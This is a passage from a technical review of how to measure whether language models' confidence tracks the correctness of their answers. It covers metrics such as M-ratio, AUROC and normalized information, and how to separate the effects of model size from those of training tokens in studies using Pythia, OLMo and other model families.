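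The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard. When difficulty varies, AUROC can also fall as accuracy rises, as it did for the calibrated models earlier.

### Meta-*d*′ and M-ratio

Meta-*d*′ expresses the quality of confidence on the same scale as *d*′. Barrett, Dienes and Seth describe it as the *d*′ that would have led to the observed confidence data if the subject had used all the information behind the answers. Dividing it by the actual *d*′ gives a measure of efficiency:

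M-ratio = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

Suppose a small model classifies 69% of the reviews correctly and has an AUROC of 0.66, while a large one classifies 84% correctly and has an AUROC of 0.70. The small model's *d*′ is 1. An ideal observer with a *d*′ of 1 would also have an AUROC of 0.66, so the model's meta-*d*′ and M-ratio are both 1. The large model's *d*′ is 2, but an ideal observer would need a *d*′ of only about 1.26 to reach an AUROC of 0.70. The large model's meta-*d*′ is therefore about 1.26, and its M-ratio is 1.26/2, or 0.63. The large model has the higher AUROC, but its confidence uses a smaller share of the information behind its answers.

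This example matches a single AUROC for simplicity. Standard software fits meta-*d*′ to the shares of correct and wrong answers at every confidence level.

Some researchers subtract *d*′ from meta-*d*′ instead of dividing by it. The difference, called M-diff, is 0 for the small model and −0.74 for the large one. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) presents both measures as ways to normalize for task performance, but the evidence from human studies favors the ratio.

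### How well the corrections work in people

Guggenmos first simulated observers whose reported confidence contained a fixed amount of extra noise while the task became easier. A measure independent of task performance should have stayed constant, but M-diff fell clearly. For example, if someone reports confidence at random, meta-*d*′ is 0 and M-diff is −*d*′, which falls as the person gets better at the task. M-ratio was much more stable, but it dropped toward zero near chance performance and declined slightly once accuracy passed about 80%.

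The same pattern appeared in the Confidence Database, a shared collection of experiments that then covered 6,912 people. Guggenmos split each person's answers into two halves and calculated *d*′ from one half and the corrected measure from the other, so that chance errors in *d*′ could not create a spurious relationship. M-diff fell by 0.17 and M-ratio by 0.08 for each additional unit of *d*′. These slopes are in different units, so they alone don't show which measure depends more on performance.

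*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) puts 17 measures on a common scale. It uses three visual experiments to test how much each measure depends on task performance. In one, 20 people each did 2,800 trials across three levels of difficulty. The other two had 466 and 484 people, who each did 210 trials, and Rahnev split each of these experiments into an easier and a harder half. The table shows how much each measure changed from the hardest to the easiest condition, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), averaged over the experiments.

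| Measure | No correction | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-*d*′ | +2.47 | −0.18 (M-ratio) | −0.58 (M-diff) |
| AUROC | +2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Rank correlation of confidence and correctness (Gamma) | +2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Ordinary correlation (Phi) | +1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | +1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

For every measure except meta-*d*′, the corrected versions compare the observed value with the one signal detection theory predicts from the person's *d*′. All five uncorrected measures rose steeply on easier tasks. All five difference measures overcorrected in all three experiments, and Rahnev advises against using them for this purpose. The ratios also overcorrected, but mostly only slightly.

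Two other measures come from explicit models of how noise affects confidence. One of them, meta-uncertainty, changed by only +0.06, but it was also much less precise than the other measures, which makes any effect look smaller. Rahnev concluded that none of the 17 measures is clearly better than M-ratio.

M-ratio has other weaknesses that matter for scaling studies. It rose by 0.27 standard deviations when Rahnev recoded the same ratings to be higher, so a difference in average confidence between models could look like a difference in efficiency. It also divides by *d*′, so it is unstable when *d*′ is small, and the smallest models in a scaling study are often close to chance. In Guggenmos's simulations, two 250-trial measurements of the same people had a correlation of only 0.2 when accuracy was 60%. With 400 to 600 trials and 80% accuracy, the correlation was about 0.8.

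Mixed difficulty is a larger problem for benchmarks. Katyal and Fleming's warning about difficulty as a cue to confidence also applies to M-ratio. Suppose a model reliably answers half of a set of two-choice questions correctly and guesses on the rest, and its confidence shows only whether it is guessing. Its accuracy is 75%, which corresponds to a *d*′ of 1.35. All its errors are guesses, as are a third of its correct answers, so its AUROC is 0.83. An ideal observer facing equally hard questions would need a *d*′ of about 2.3 to match that AUROC, which gives an M-ratio of 1.7. The model would seem to have more information about its answers than it used to choose them, although its confidence only separates guesses from other answers.

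### Where M-ratio works for language models

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies M-ratio to tasks that suit it. In three tasks, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been removed from it. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others, and rated its confidence after every answer.

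Every M-ratio was between 0.5 and 1. On the first task, GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ in *d*′, but GPT-5's M-ratio was 0.16 higher. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's *d*′ was more than twice that of either other model, and a higher *d*′ would raise AUROC even for an ideal observer. GPT-5's M-ratio was also higher on this task, but the differences were too uncertain for Servajean and Servajean to call them practically meaningful.

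### Why M-ratio fails on open-ended questions

Calculating *d*′ requires a choice between two options, which a model doesn't make when it answers a question like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" Cacioli points out that some researchers instead treat "correct" and "wrong" as the two options and the model's confidence as its choice between them. They then calculate both *d*′ and meta-*d*′ from the same table of confidence against correctness.

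Suppose a model has high confidence in 70% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Treating these as the hit and false-alarm rates gives *d*′ = z(70%) − z(30%) = 1.05. Meta-*d*′ measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which is the same calculation, so it is also 1.05 and M-ratio is 1. M-ratio would be 1 whether the model got 40% or 90% of the questions right, because the calculation doesn't use accuracy.

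*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports M-ratios for six models on multiple-choice questions and math problems, ranging from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. Its definitions of *d*′ and meta-*d*′ differ only in the confidence threshold, so the ratios reflect how the thresholds relate to each other, not how much of the available information each model used.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) avoids the forced ratio for generated answers. It asks the model whether it knows the answer and calculates z(share of "yes" when correct) − z(share of "yes" when wrong). This difference validly measures how well confidence tracks correctness, but like AUROC, it does not correct for task performance.

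Another way to keep M-ratio is to turn each question into a statement that the model must judge true or false. This gives the model a real two-way choice, but recognizing a false statement is a different task from producing an answer.

### An information measure for any task

For open-ended questions, Cacioli replaces M-ratio with a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that disappears once we see the confidence:

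normalized information = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

The measure divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the entropy of correctness, −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*), where *a* is accuracy. This entropy is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0.47 bits at 90%, where guessing that every answer is correct would be right 90% of the time. The mutual information is the entropy of correctness minus the average entropy that remains once confidence is known. The ratio is 0 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when it separates correct from wrong answers perfectly.

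Dayan works through the data of one person who judged which way a striped pattern was tilted:

| Confidence | Correct | Wrong | Total | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 415 | 5 | 420 | 0.093 bits |
| Low | 440 | 138 | 578 | 0.793 bits |
| All answers | 855 | 143 | 998 | 0.593 bits |

The average entropy within the two levels is (420 × 0.093 + 578 × 0.793)/998, or 0.498 bits. Knowing the confidence level therefore removes 0.094 bits (calculated before rounding), or 16% of the overall entropy of 0.593 bits.

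This calculation needs only graded answers and confidence levels, so it works for any kind of question. But dividing by the entropy doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. We can check this with two kinds of model whose confidence is equally good at every accuracy, though in different senses. One is the ideal observer from signal detection theory, whose M-ratio is always 1. The other is the earlier hypothetical model with a constant AUROC of 0.80, which gives high confidence to 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

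| Accuracy | Normalized information, ideal observer | Normalized information, constant AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 84% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 93% | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The measure rises more than fivefold for the ideal observer and falls by about a fifth for the model with constant AUROC. A scaling study could therefore report a large improvement or a slight decline without any change in how well the models use their information or rank their answers. Normalized information can be used on tasks where M-ratio is undefined, but it still depends on accuracy. In Cacioli's comparison of four models, it gave the same ranking as AUROC.

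Dayan also proposed dividing by the information that an ideal observer with the same *d*′ would provide, which is 0.052 bits at a *d*′ of 1. The ideal observer then scores 1 at every accuracy, but the calculation requires *d*′, so it works only for two-choice tasks. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, Fitousi (2025) tested related measures on 140 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same face. All the measures correlated with M-ratio, at 0.53 or more, but Fitousi did not settle how much they depend on task performance.

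The number of confidence levels also affects the result. More levels can carry more information, so comparing models requires the same rule for dividing confidence into bins. Stated confidence complicates this because models use few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang found that the three most common values on a scale from 0 to 100 made up between 78% and 92% of each model's responses.

Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information because accuracy differs between bins by chance. With 1,000 answers and eight bins, confidence scores unrelated to correctness would still yield about 0.005 bits on average. That is 0.5% of the entropy at 50% accuracy but 1.8% at 95%, so the bias as a share of entropy is larger for more accurate models. Cacioli estimated the bias by shuffling the confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times and subtracted the average mutual information from the original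 estimate.

Free software covers most of these measures. The Python package *metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) includes Rahnev's 17 measures and information-based ones. Meyen's *estimateMetaI* provides an R function for Dayan's measures and for a different normalization called relative metainformation.

### Regression on accuracy

A researcher can also correct for accuracy without a theory of confidence by plotting a metric such as AUROC against accuracy across models, fitting a line, and testing whether larger models lie above it. This can work with many models, but most scaling studies have only a handful.

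The averages that Dai and Wang report over three question sets show the problem:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Accuracy and AUROC have a correlation of 0.82 across the six models. AUROC rises by 0.08 on the fitted line for every ten points of accuracy, close to the 0.07 that Grimbly found in the Qwen2.5 family. But with only six models, the 95% confidence interval for this slope runs from 0.002 to 0.16, and without Qwen3-30B it includes zero.

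Uncertainty in the slope affects any adjusted comparison. The larger Qwen3 model has an AUROC 0.08 higher than the smaller one and is 11 points more accurate. With the fitted slope, the accuracy gap accounts for 0.09 of AUROC, so the adjusted difference is about −0.01. With the slopes at the two ends of the interval, the adjusted difference ranges from +0.08 to −0.09. The data are therefore compatible with a clear advantage for the larger model, no difference, or a clear disadvantage.

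Adding size to the regression makes the estimates even less certain, because size and accuracy usually rise together. If their correlation across models is 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Testing each model on more questions would make its measurements more precise, but it wouldn't add models or weaken the correlation between size and accuracy.

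Chance errors can also create a relationship between a metric and task performance when the metric is calculated partly from performance, as M-ratio is. If *d*′ is too high by chance, M-ratio is too low, and the regression shows a negative slope. Guggenmos recommends the split-half approach described above, with *d*′ and the metric calculated from different answers. Adjusting for performance can also remove part of a real difference if people who are better at a task are also better at judging their answers, and the same would apply to models.

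Regression is more useful on individual answers, where one model can supply thousands of data points. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) adjusted for the difficulty of each question and found that one model's confidence still predicted whether its answers were correct. This is evidence about that model's self-knowledge, but a researcher would have to repeat the analysis across many models to learn whether the relationship strengthens with size.

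Models with the same accuracy can also differ widely in AUROC for reasons unrelated to size. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to state a confidence for each question close to its accuracy on questions it answered with similar consistency. Across three question sets, AUROC rose by 0.17 on average, while accuracy changed by about one point. On GSM8K math problems, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. If a developer gave this kind of training only to its larger models, those models would lie well above the regression line, and the effect of training would look like an effect of size.

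## Separating parameter count from training tokens

A developer that builds a larger model usually trains it on more text. If the larger model's confidence better predicts which of its answers are correct, either the extra parameters or the extra text could be the reason. Adjusting for accuracy can't show which, because both raise accuracy.

### The identification problem

Suppose a metric such as AUROC depends on the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* in a simple way:

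metric = *c* + *x* log₁₀ *N* + *y* log₁₀ *D*

Here *x* is the gain from ten times as many parameters with the same amount of text, and *y* is the gain from ten times as much text at the same size. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Then *D* = 20*N*, and log₁₀ *D* is log₁₀ *N* + 1.3, which gives:

metric = (*c* + 1.3*y*) + (*x* + *y*) log₁₀ *N*

A plot of the metric against size has a slope of *x* + *y*. Every pair of values with that sum fits the data equally well, and testing more models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't separate *x* from *y*.

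Take the case where parameters have no effect (*x* = 0) and tokens do (*y* = 0.04):

| Parameters | Tokens at 20 per parameter | AUROC at 20 tokens per parameter | AUROC if every model gets 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.68 | 0.68 |

With 20 tokens per parameter, AUROC rises by 0.04 for every tenfold increase in size, entirely because the larger models see more tokens. With the same number of tokens for every model, AUROC stays flat, since adding parameters alone has no effect. With equal training compute, which is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, a model with ten times the parameters would see a tenth of the tokens, so AUROC would fall with size, with a slope of *x* − *y* = 0 − 0.04 = −0.04.

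Real families rarely keep the ratio exactly constant, so *x* and *y* can in principle be estimated. But if log *N* and log *D* have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each estimate is about seven times what it would be if the two logs were uncorrelated.

### Fixed tokens, checkpoints and grids

The simplest solution is to train models of every size on the same tokens, as Kadavath and colleagues did with 850 billion. The slope is then *x*, at least for that amount of text. But larger models get fewer tokens per parameter, so a flat curve could mean that they haven't had enough text to make use of their size.

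Across checkpoints from a single training run, the parameter count stays fixed while the number of training tokens grows, so the slope is *y*, although the learning rate complicates this.

A full grid, with several sizes at several token counts, gives both estimates. It can also show whether the effect of size depends on the amount of text, a possibility the formula above rules out. Suppose that between 20 billion and 200 billion tokens, a small model's AUROC stays at 0.60 while a large model's rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The effect of size is then zero at 20 billion tokens and 0.10 at 200 billion, so no single value of *x* is correct.

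A grid of model sizes and token counts also helps separate out the effect of accuracy, because some small models trained on many tokens will be as accurate as large models trained on few. If size and tokens affect AUROC only through accuracy, all the models should lie on one curve of AUROC against accuracy. If large models have higher AUROC than small models of the same accuracy, accuracy alone doesn't explain their advantage, although the models may still differ in which questions they get wrong.

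#### Unfinished learning-rate schedules

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it briefly at the start of training and then lower it gradually until the end. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, dropped sharply once the learning rate began its final decline.

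A checkpoint saved 30 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run probably predicts text less well than a model whose training ended at 30 billion tokens, because the checkpoint's learning rate is still high. When a metric improves late in a run, the cause could be the extra tokens, the falling learning rate, or both.

Comparing models of different sizes at the same checkpoint is safer if they all follow the same learning-rate schedule. To compare token counts, a researcher can train at a constant learning rate, copy the model at each count of interest, and lower the rate only while training the copy. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports that this cooldown can match the usual gradual schedule even when it takes less than 20% of the training steps.

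Sharing a training run also reduces the number of tokens needed for a grid. Separate runs that produce finished models at 25, 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens need 375 billion tokens in total. If the models share one run at a constant learning rate and each spends the last 20% of its tokens on its own cooldown, the total is 235 billion. However, the models are not independent repetitions, because they share much of their training.

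### Pythia as a test bed

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces a set of models for this kind of research, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order. The release includes 154 checkpoints for every size, and a second set of models in the same sizes trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed.

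Because the token count is fixed, the smallest model has about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest has 25. Size is not quite the only difference between the models, because the peak learning rate also falls from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.00012 for the largest, as is normal when developers train larger models.

The estimated effect of model size also depends on whether size includes embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. They make up about 73% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model and 4% in the largest. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out for most analyses. The largest model is 168 times the size of the smallest with embeddings and 599 times without them. An AUROC gain of 0.10 across the whole set would therefore be 0.045 per tenfold increase in size with embeddings and 0.036 without them.

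The checkpoints have already shown one case where the effect of training depends on model size. After about 45% of training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose key terms were common in the training text. This pattern was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent in smaller models. If confidence behaves similarly, a comparison at one token count can miss an effect that appears at another.

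#### Lower calibration error at the same accuracy

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, used Pythia for an early controlled study of calibration. They tested all eight sizes, plus a series of checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, on three tasks:

- Predicting the next token in ordinary text. ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and the largest model. Over the course of training, it fell early and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising.
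- Predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text. Larger models had both higher accuracy and lower ECE, and training had a strong effect too.
- Answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy was only slightly better than chance at every size, but ECE fell steadily as size increased.

In the MMLU result, the models were trained on the same text and had nearly the same accuracy, so neither training text nor accuracy can explain the fall in ECE. The larger models' confidences were lower and covered a narrower range, which brought them closer to the models' low accuracy.

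Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be "more aware of their own capability". This could be true of their average performance on MMLU, but the result doesn't show that the models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. If an overconfident model's confidence fell by the same small amount on every answer, its ECE would improve but its AUROC would stay the same. Zhu and colleagues report ECE and accuracy but not AUROC, so we can't tell whether this happened in the Pythia models.

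The lower confidence may also be unrelated to the content of the questions. A small model might assign a high probability to the letter A whatever the question is. If larger models have a weaker bias toward particular letters, their confidence moves toward 25% and ECE improves.

The checkpoints of the 1.4-billion model showed a similar pattern on MMLU. Accuracy barely rose during training, while ECE fell until the last checkpoint, where it increased. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. But Pythia was trained on 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, less than one full pass, so it had little opportunity to overfit through repetition. The last checkpoint is also the only one with a finished learning-rate schedule, which could have changed its confidence. With only one run, the increase could also be due to chance.

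Zhu and colleagues repeated the size comparison in four other families. ECE fell steadily with size in LLaMA-2, FLAN-T5 and OPT, but LLaMA had outliers. They concluded that factors other than size may influence the trend.

#### Ranking quality at fixed tokens

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) provide the missing measure for four Pythia sizes in *Detection Without Correction*. They asked the models 500 questions from TriviaQA and used the probability of the answer, adjusted for its length, as the confidence score.

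| Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 9.6% | 0.575 |
| 410 million | 21.0% | 0.711 |
| 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.749 |
| 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.761 |

All four models were trained on the same tokens, so extra text can't explain why AUROC rises with size. Most of the gain is between the two smallest models. The smallest got only 48 questions right, so its AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.09. The difference of 0.012 between the two largest could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports a comparison involving the largest model's AUROC as 0.101 in a table and 0.157 in the text, which makes that AUROC less certain.

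Accuracy more than quadruples over the same range. AUROC rises by about 0.05 for each ten points of accuracy, close to the 0.07 that Grimbly found in the Qwen2.5 family. Fixing the number of training tokens therefore removes one explanation for the trend, but differences in accuracy could still explain it.

*Hallucination Detox* (2024) tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters at 20 evenly spaced training checkpoints. Measures of hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, fluctuated throughout training and had not settled by the end. Model size had almost no effect on one of these measures, SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated answers agree with each other. If a metric fluctuates this much between checkpoints, a comparison of model sizes should average several neighboring checkpoints.

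### Models trained on a knowledge graph

In ordinary training text, the same fact can appear many times in different words, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to how often a model has seen it. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object (for example, an album, "has track" and the name of a song). Each fact appeared exactly once per pass through the data.

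The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The researchers trained them on 1%, 10% or 100% of the data, which contained about 6.5 million, 65 million and 556 million facts respectively. Training lasted up to 200 passes on the smallest sample, 20 on the middle one and 2 on the full set. Each run had a learning-rate schedule fitted to its length, so the comparisons of training length don't include runs stopped partway through a schedule.

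To test a model, the researchers gave it a subject and a relation and asked it for the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair.

#### Hallucination rates

On a fixed set of facts, larger models and models trained longer hallucinated less. The largest model, trained longest on the 1% sample, still hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen. This fell to about 1.5% when it always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling one. To get down to 5%, a model had to be about ten times larger than the usual rule for compute-efficient training suggests.

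Every model hallucinated at least half the time on facts it had not seen. The models could not have worked out many of these facts, such as dates of birth. Getting close to the lowest hallucination rate on seen facts took 20 or more passes over the training data, but training for that long eventually made the models worse on unseen facts.

Training on more facts raised the hallucination rate for a given model size and number of passes, because there was more to memorize. This complicates the formula with *x* and *y*. The longest runs all had about 520,000 training steps, which meant 200 passes over the smallest sample, 20 over the middle one or 2 over the full set. These runs processed the same number of tokens but had different effects. A study of training tokens should therefore report the amount of distinct text and the number of passes over it separately. Hron and colleagues suspect that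 more text helps in ordinary training because it repeats many facts.

#### Detecting the remaining hallucinations

Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to recognize each model's hallucinations. They sampled five answers to every question from the training set, used 90% of this data to train the detectors, and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The detectors varied in two ways:

| | Sentence task: judge the complete answer | Token task: find the first wrong token |
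|---|---|---|
| Head detector | Trains a new output layer and leaves the language model unchanged | Does the same, using the model's internal state at each token |
| Full detector | Retrains a copy of the whole model to judge the answer | Retrains a copy of the whole model to judge each token |

Full detectors did better than head detectors. Their accuracy rose with the size of the language model, but Hron and colleagues point out that this is misleading. If a model hallucinates only 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time.

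They therefore preferred AUPR, the precision-recall measure that Ding and colleagues used for image classifiers. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations. By this measure the trend reversed, and the detectors did worse as models grew larger and trained for longer. The sentence task gave better AUPR than the token task, although the token task usually gave higher accuracy.

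Hron and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations of larger models are harder to detect. They write that AUPR does not depend on the proportion of hallucinations, but it does. Suppose a detector always flags 80% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers:

| Hallucination rate | Hallucinations flagged, as a share of all answers | Correct answers flagged, as a share of all answers | Precision |
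|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| 5% | 4% | 9.5% | 30% |

The detector separates the two kinds of answer equally well in both rows, but precision falls by two thirds because hallucinations are rarer. AUPR should therefore fall as models improve, even if their hallucinations are no harder to detect. Hron and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that differences in hallucination rate strongly affected their detectors.

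Larger models may also make errors that are harder to recognize, as the near misses in the section on AUROC suggest. But the reported AUPR can't separate this effect from that of the lower error rate. Computing AUROC on the same test answers would help, as would drawing test sets in which half of each model's answers are hallucinations. The detectors would still have been trained on unequal shares of hallucinations, so their training data would need the same balancing.

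Even with that correction, the experiment would indicate how much information about errors a trained detector can extract, not how well the model's own confidence tracks those errors, which is the usual sense of self-knowledge. The detectors were trained on more than a million labeled examples, and the full version also changed the model's parameters.

### Disagreement between models

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of models that differ only in their random starting point or the order of their training text, and check how much their predictions disagree. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that uncertainty estimates from ensembles and related methods change predictably with model size and the amount of data.

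*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) studied this in much larger language models. It measured disagreement by how much the loss falls when the ensemble members' predictions are combined, and called this the spread. The spread shrank in proportion to *N* to the power −*γ*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *γ* was between 0.08 and 0.20. In the Pythia model family, *γ* was 0.138, which means that models with ten times as many parameters have 27% less spread.

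An ensemble can't reveal errors that all its members share, so less disagreement doesn't mean a better uncertainty estimate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that these shared errors shrink faster than the disagreement as models grow. For Pythia, disagreement accounted for 8.1% of the avoidable loss at 14 million parameters and 11.7% at 405 million. This calculation requires an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach, which nobody knows. The trend reversed in all four public families tested when that minimum was set to zero, an extreme assumption.

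#### Size and text in the ensemble study

The families in this study differ in how the amount of training text changes with model size. Every Pythia model is trained on the same 300 billion tokens. In Delphi, parameters grow 22-fold, from 447 million to 9.7 billion, while training tokens grow about 131-fold, from 1.2 billion to 160 billion. Delphi's spread also falls faster, with a *γ* of 0.200 against Pythia's 0.138. The extra text is one possible explanation for the difference.

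But Pythia's *γ* is also 0.200 when the fit leaves out its two smallest sizes. In another check, removing runs with unusually high loss lowered Pythia's *γ* from 0.169 to 0.138. The difference between the families is no larger than the effect of choosing which models to include, so it isn't evidence that more text reduces disagreement.

To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained their own grid of small models, with 0.86 million to 170 million parameters. These models read text one byte at a time, which is about one character in English. For each amount of text, the researchers branched off from a run at a constant learning rate and did a separate cooldown. Once a model had seen about 25 bytes per parameter, more text changed the spread very little, but larger models still had a smaller spread. For this measure, *y* is therefore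 close to zero after the early part of training, and the decline comes mainly from *x*.

This is one of the clearest separations of parameter count from training text so far, but it concerns disagreement about the next byte in very small models. Confidence in a complete answer may behave differently.

The best uncertainty score also changed with size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested which score better predicted where a model's predictions would differ from those of a stronger reference model. In the small byte-level models, the entropy of a single model's prediction did better than the spread at every size. At the largest Delphi size, the spread explained 35% of the variation and entropy explained 12%. Two studies that each used only one of these scores could therefore reach different conclusions about scaling.

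Their calibration results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues for next-token prediction. Across ten Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, ECE ranged only from 0.004 to 0.016. In Qwen2.5, it was 0.008 lower at 72 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion. Even small models have little room to improve their calibration on this task.

### Newer checkpoints and missing token counts

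Pythia's low accuracy on difficult benchmarks limits what it can show about current models. OLMo 3, a more recent family with public checkpoints, has models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to distinguish true statements from false ones. The table shows the probes' error with a million labeled examples:

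| Point in training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint (10,000 steps for the smaller model, 15,000 for the larger) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first training stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Error is lower with more training and with larger size. The finished 7-billion-parameter model has almost the same error as the 32-billion-parameter model at the end of the larger model's first training stage, so comparing models at different points in training could hide nearly all of the difference between the sizes. The later stages can also use different text, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of token count. Recognizing that a given statement is true is also different from knowing whether one's own answer is correct.

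*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) studied self-knowledge more directly, using confidence adapters on the same two OLMo 3 sizes. These adapters are small additions to a model that learn to estimate whether its answers are correct. Later checkpoints tended to contain more internal features that an adapter could learn from. Training can therefore increase the information available about a model's errors without changing its size.

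For many other families, outsiders can't separate the effect of model size from that of training text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the entropy of the text that models generate with their loss on text written by people. The two should be equal, but the models' entropy was too high and grew as they wrote more. The gap hardly changed with size in Pythia and Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles and stories, but in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, ten times as many parameters reduced it by about 26%.

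Cao and colleagues suspect that changes in the training text explain why the newer families improve more. They couldn't test this because Pythia is the only one of the four families whose training details are public. They call for experiments with controlled data.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also lacked this information, so it used accuracy as a proxy for the combined effect of parameters, training text and compute. Among base models, in the settings where its theory predicts good calibration, calibration error had no correlation with accuracy. This doesn't show that parameters and text each have no effect, because there would also be no correlation if more parameters lowered calibration error and more text raised it by the same amount.

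## Data mix, distillation and post-training

Two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens can still differ in where those tokens came from, whether the model learned partly from a larger one, and how developers fine-tuned it. Each of these differences can change accuracy, confidence or both.

The training recipe can matter more than size and token count together. *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report from Mistral AI, tested several developers' base models, which have only been pretrained on general text. On the trivia set TriviaQA, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 78.8% and Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 70.3%. On the math set MATH, Gemma 3 scored 48.7% and Qwen3 scored 62.0%. Qwen3 did worse on trivia even though it is slightly larger and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, three times the 12 trillion that the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025)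 gives for its model. AUROC depends on which questions a model gets wrong, so the difference in AUROC between these two models could also change from trivia to math for reasons unrelated to size.

### Two models with different training text

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's trained estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects the model's own knowledge or only how hard a question is in general. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and roughly equal capability. Model A trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, while Model B trained on one copy of that dataset mixed with one copy of a larger, lower-quality collection of web pages.

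Most questions can't show which is true, because both models got them right or both got them wrong. The comparison therefore used only the 650 TriviaQA test questions that A alone got right and the 826 that B alone got right.

Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other model got right. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, both models would have a higher average on the same group of questions, even if one model were more confident overall.

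But a model doesn't need special access to its own knowledge to produce this pattern. The researchers had trained each model's P(IK) on that model's own results. If A did well on sports questions, for example, A's P(IK) could learn this from the results, as an outside observer could.

A second experiment tested for special access. The researchers trained each model twice, once to predict which questions A can answer and once to predict which ones B can answer. The table shows the AUROC of these predictions:

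| Model making the prediction | Predicting A's knowledge | Predicting B's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Model B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B predicted its own knowledge better than model A did, but A predicted its own knowledge no better than B did. One possible explanation is that each model has an advantage in predicting itself and B is also the better predictor in general. If these two effects add, each is about 0.013. They cancel when the models predict A's knowledge and combine when they predict B's.

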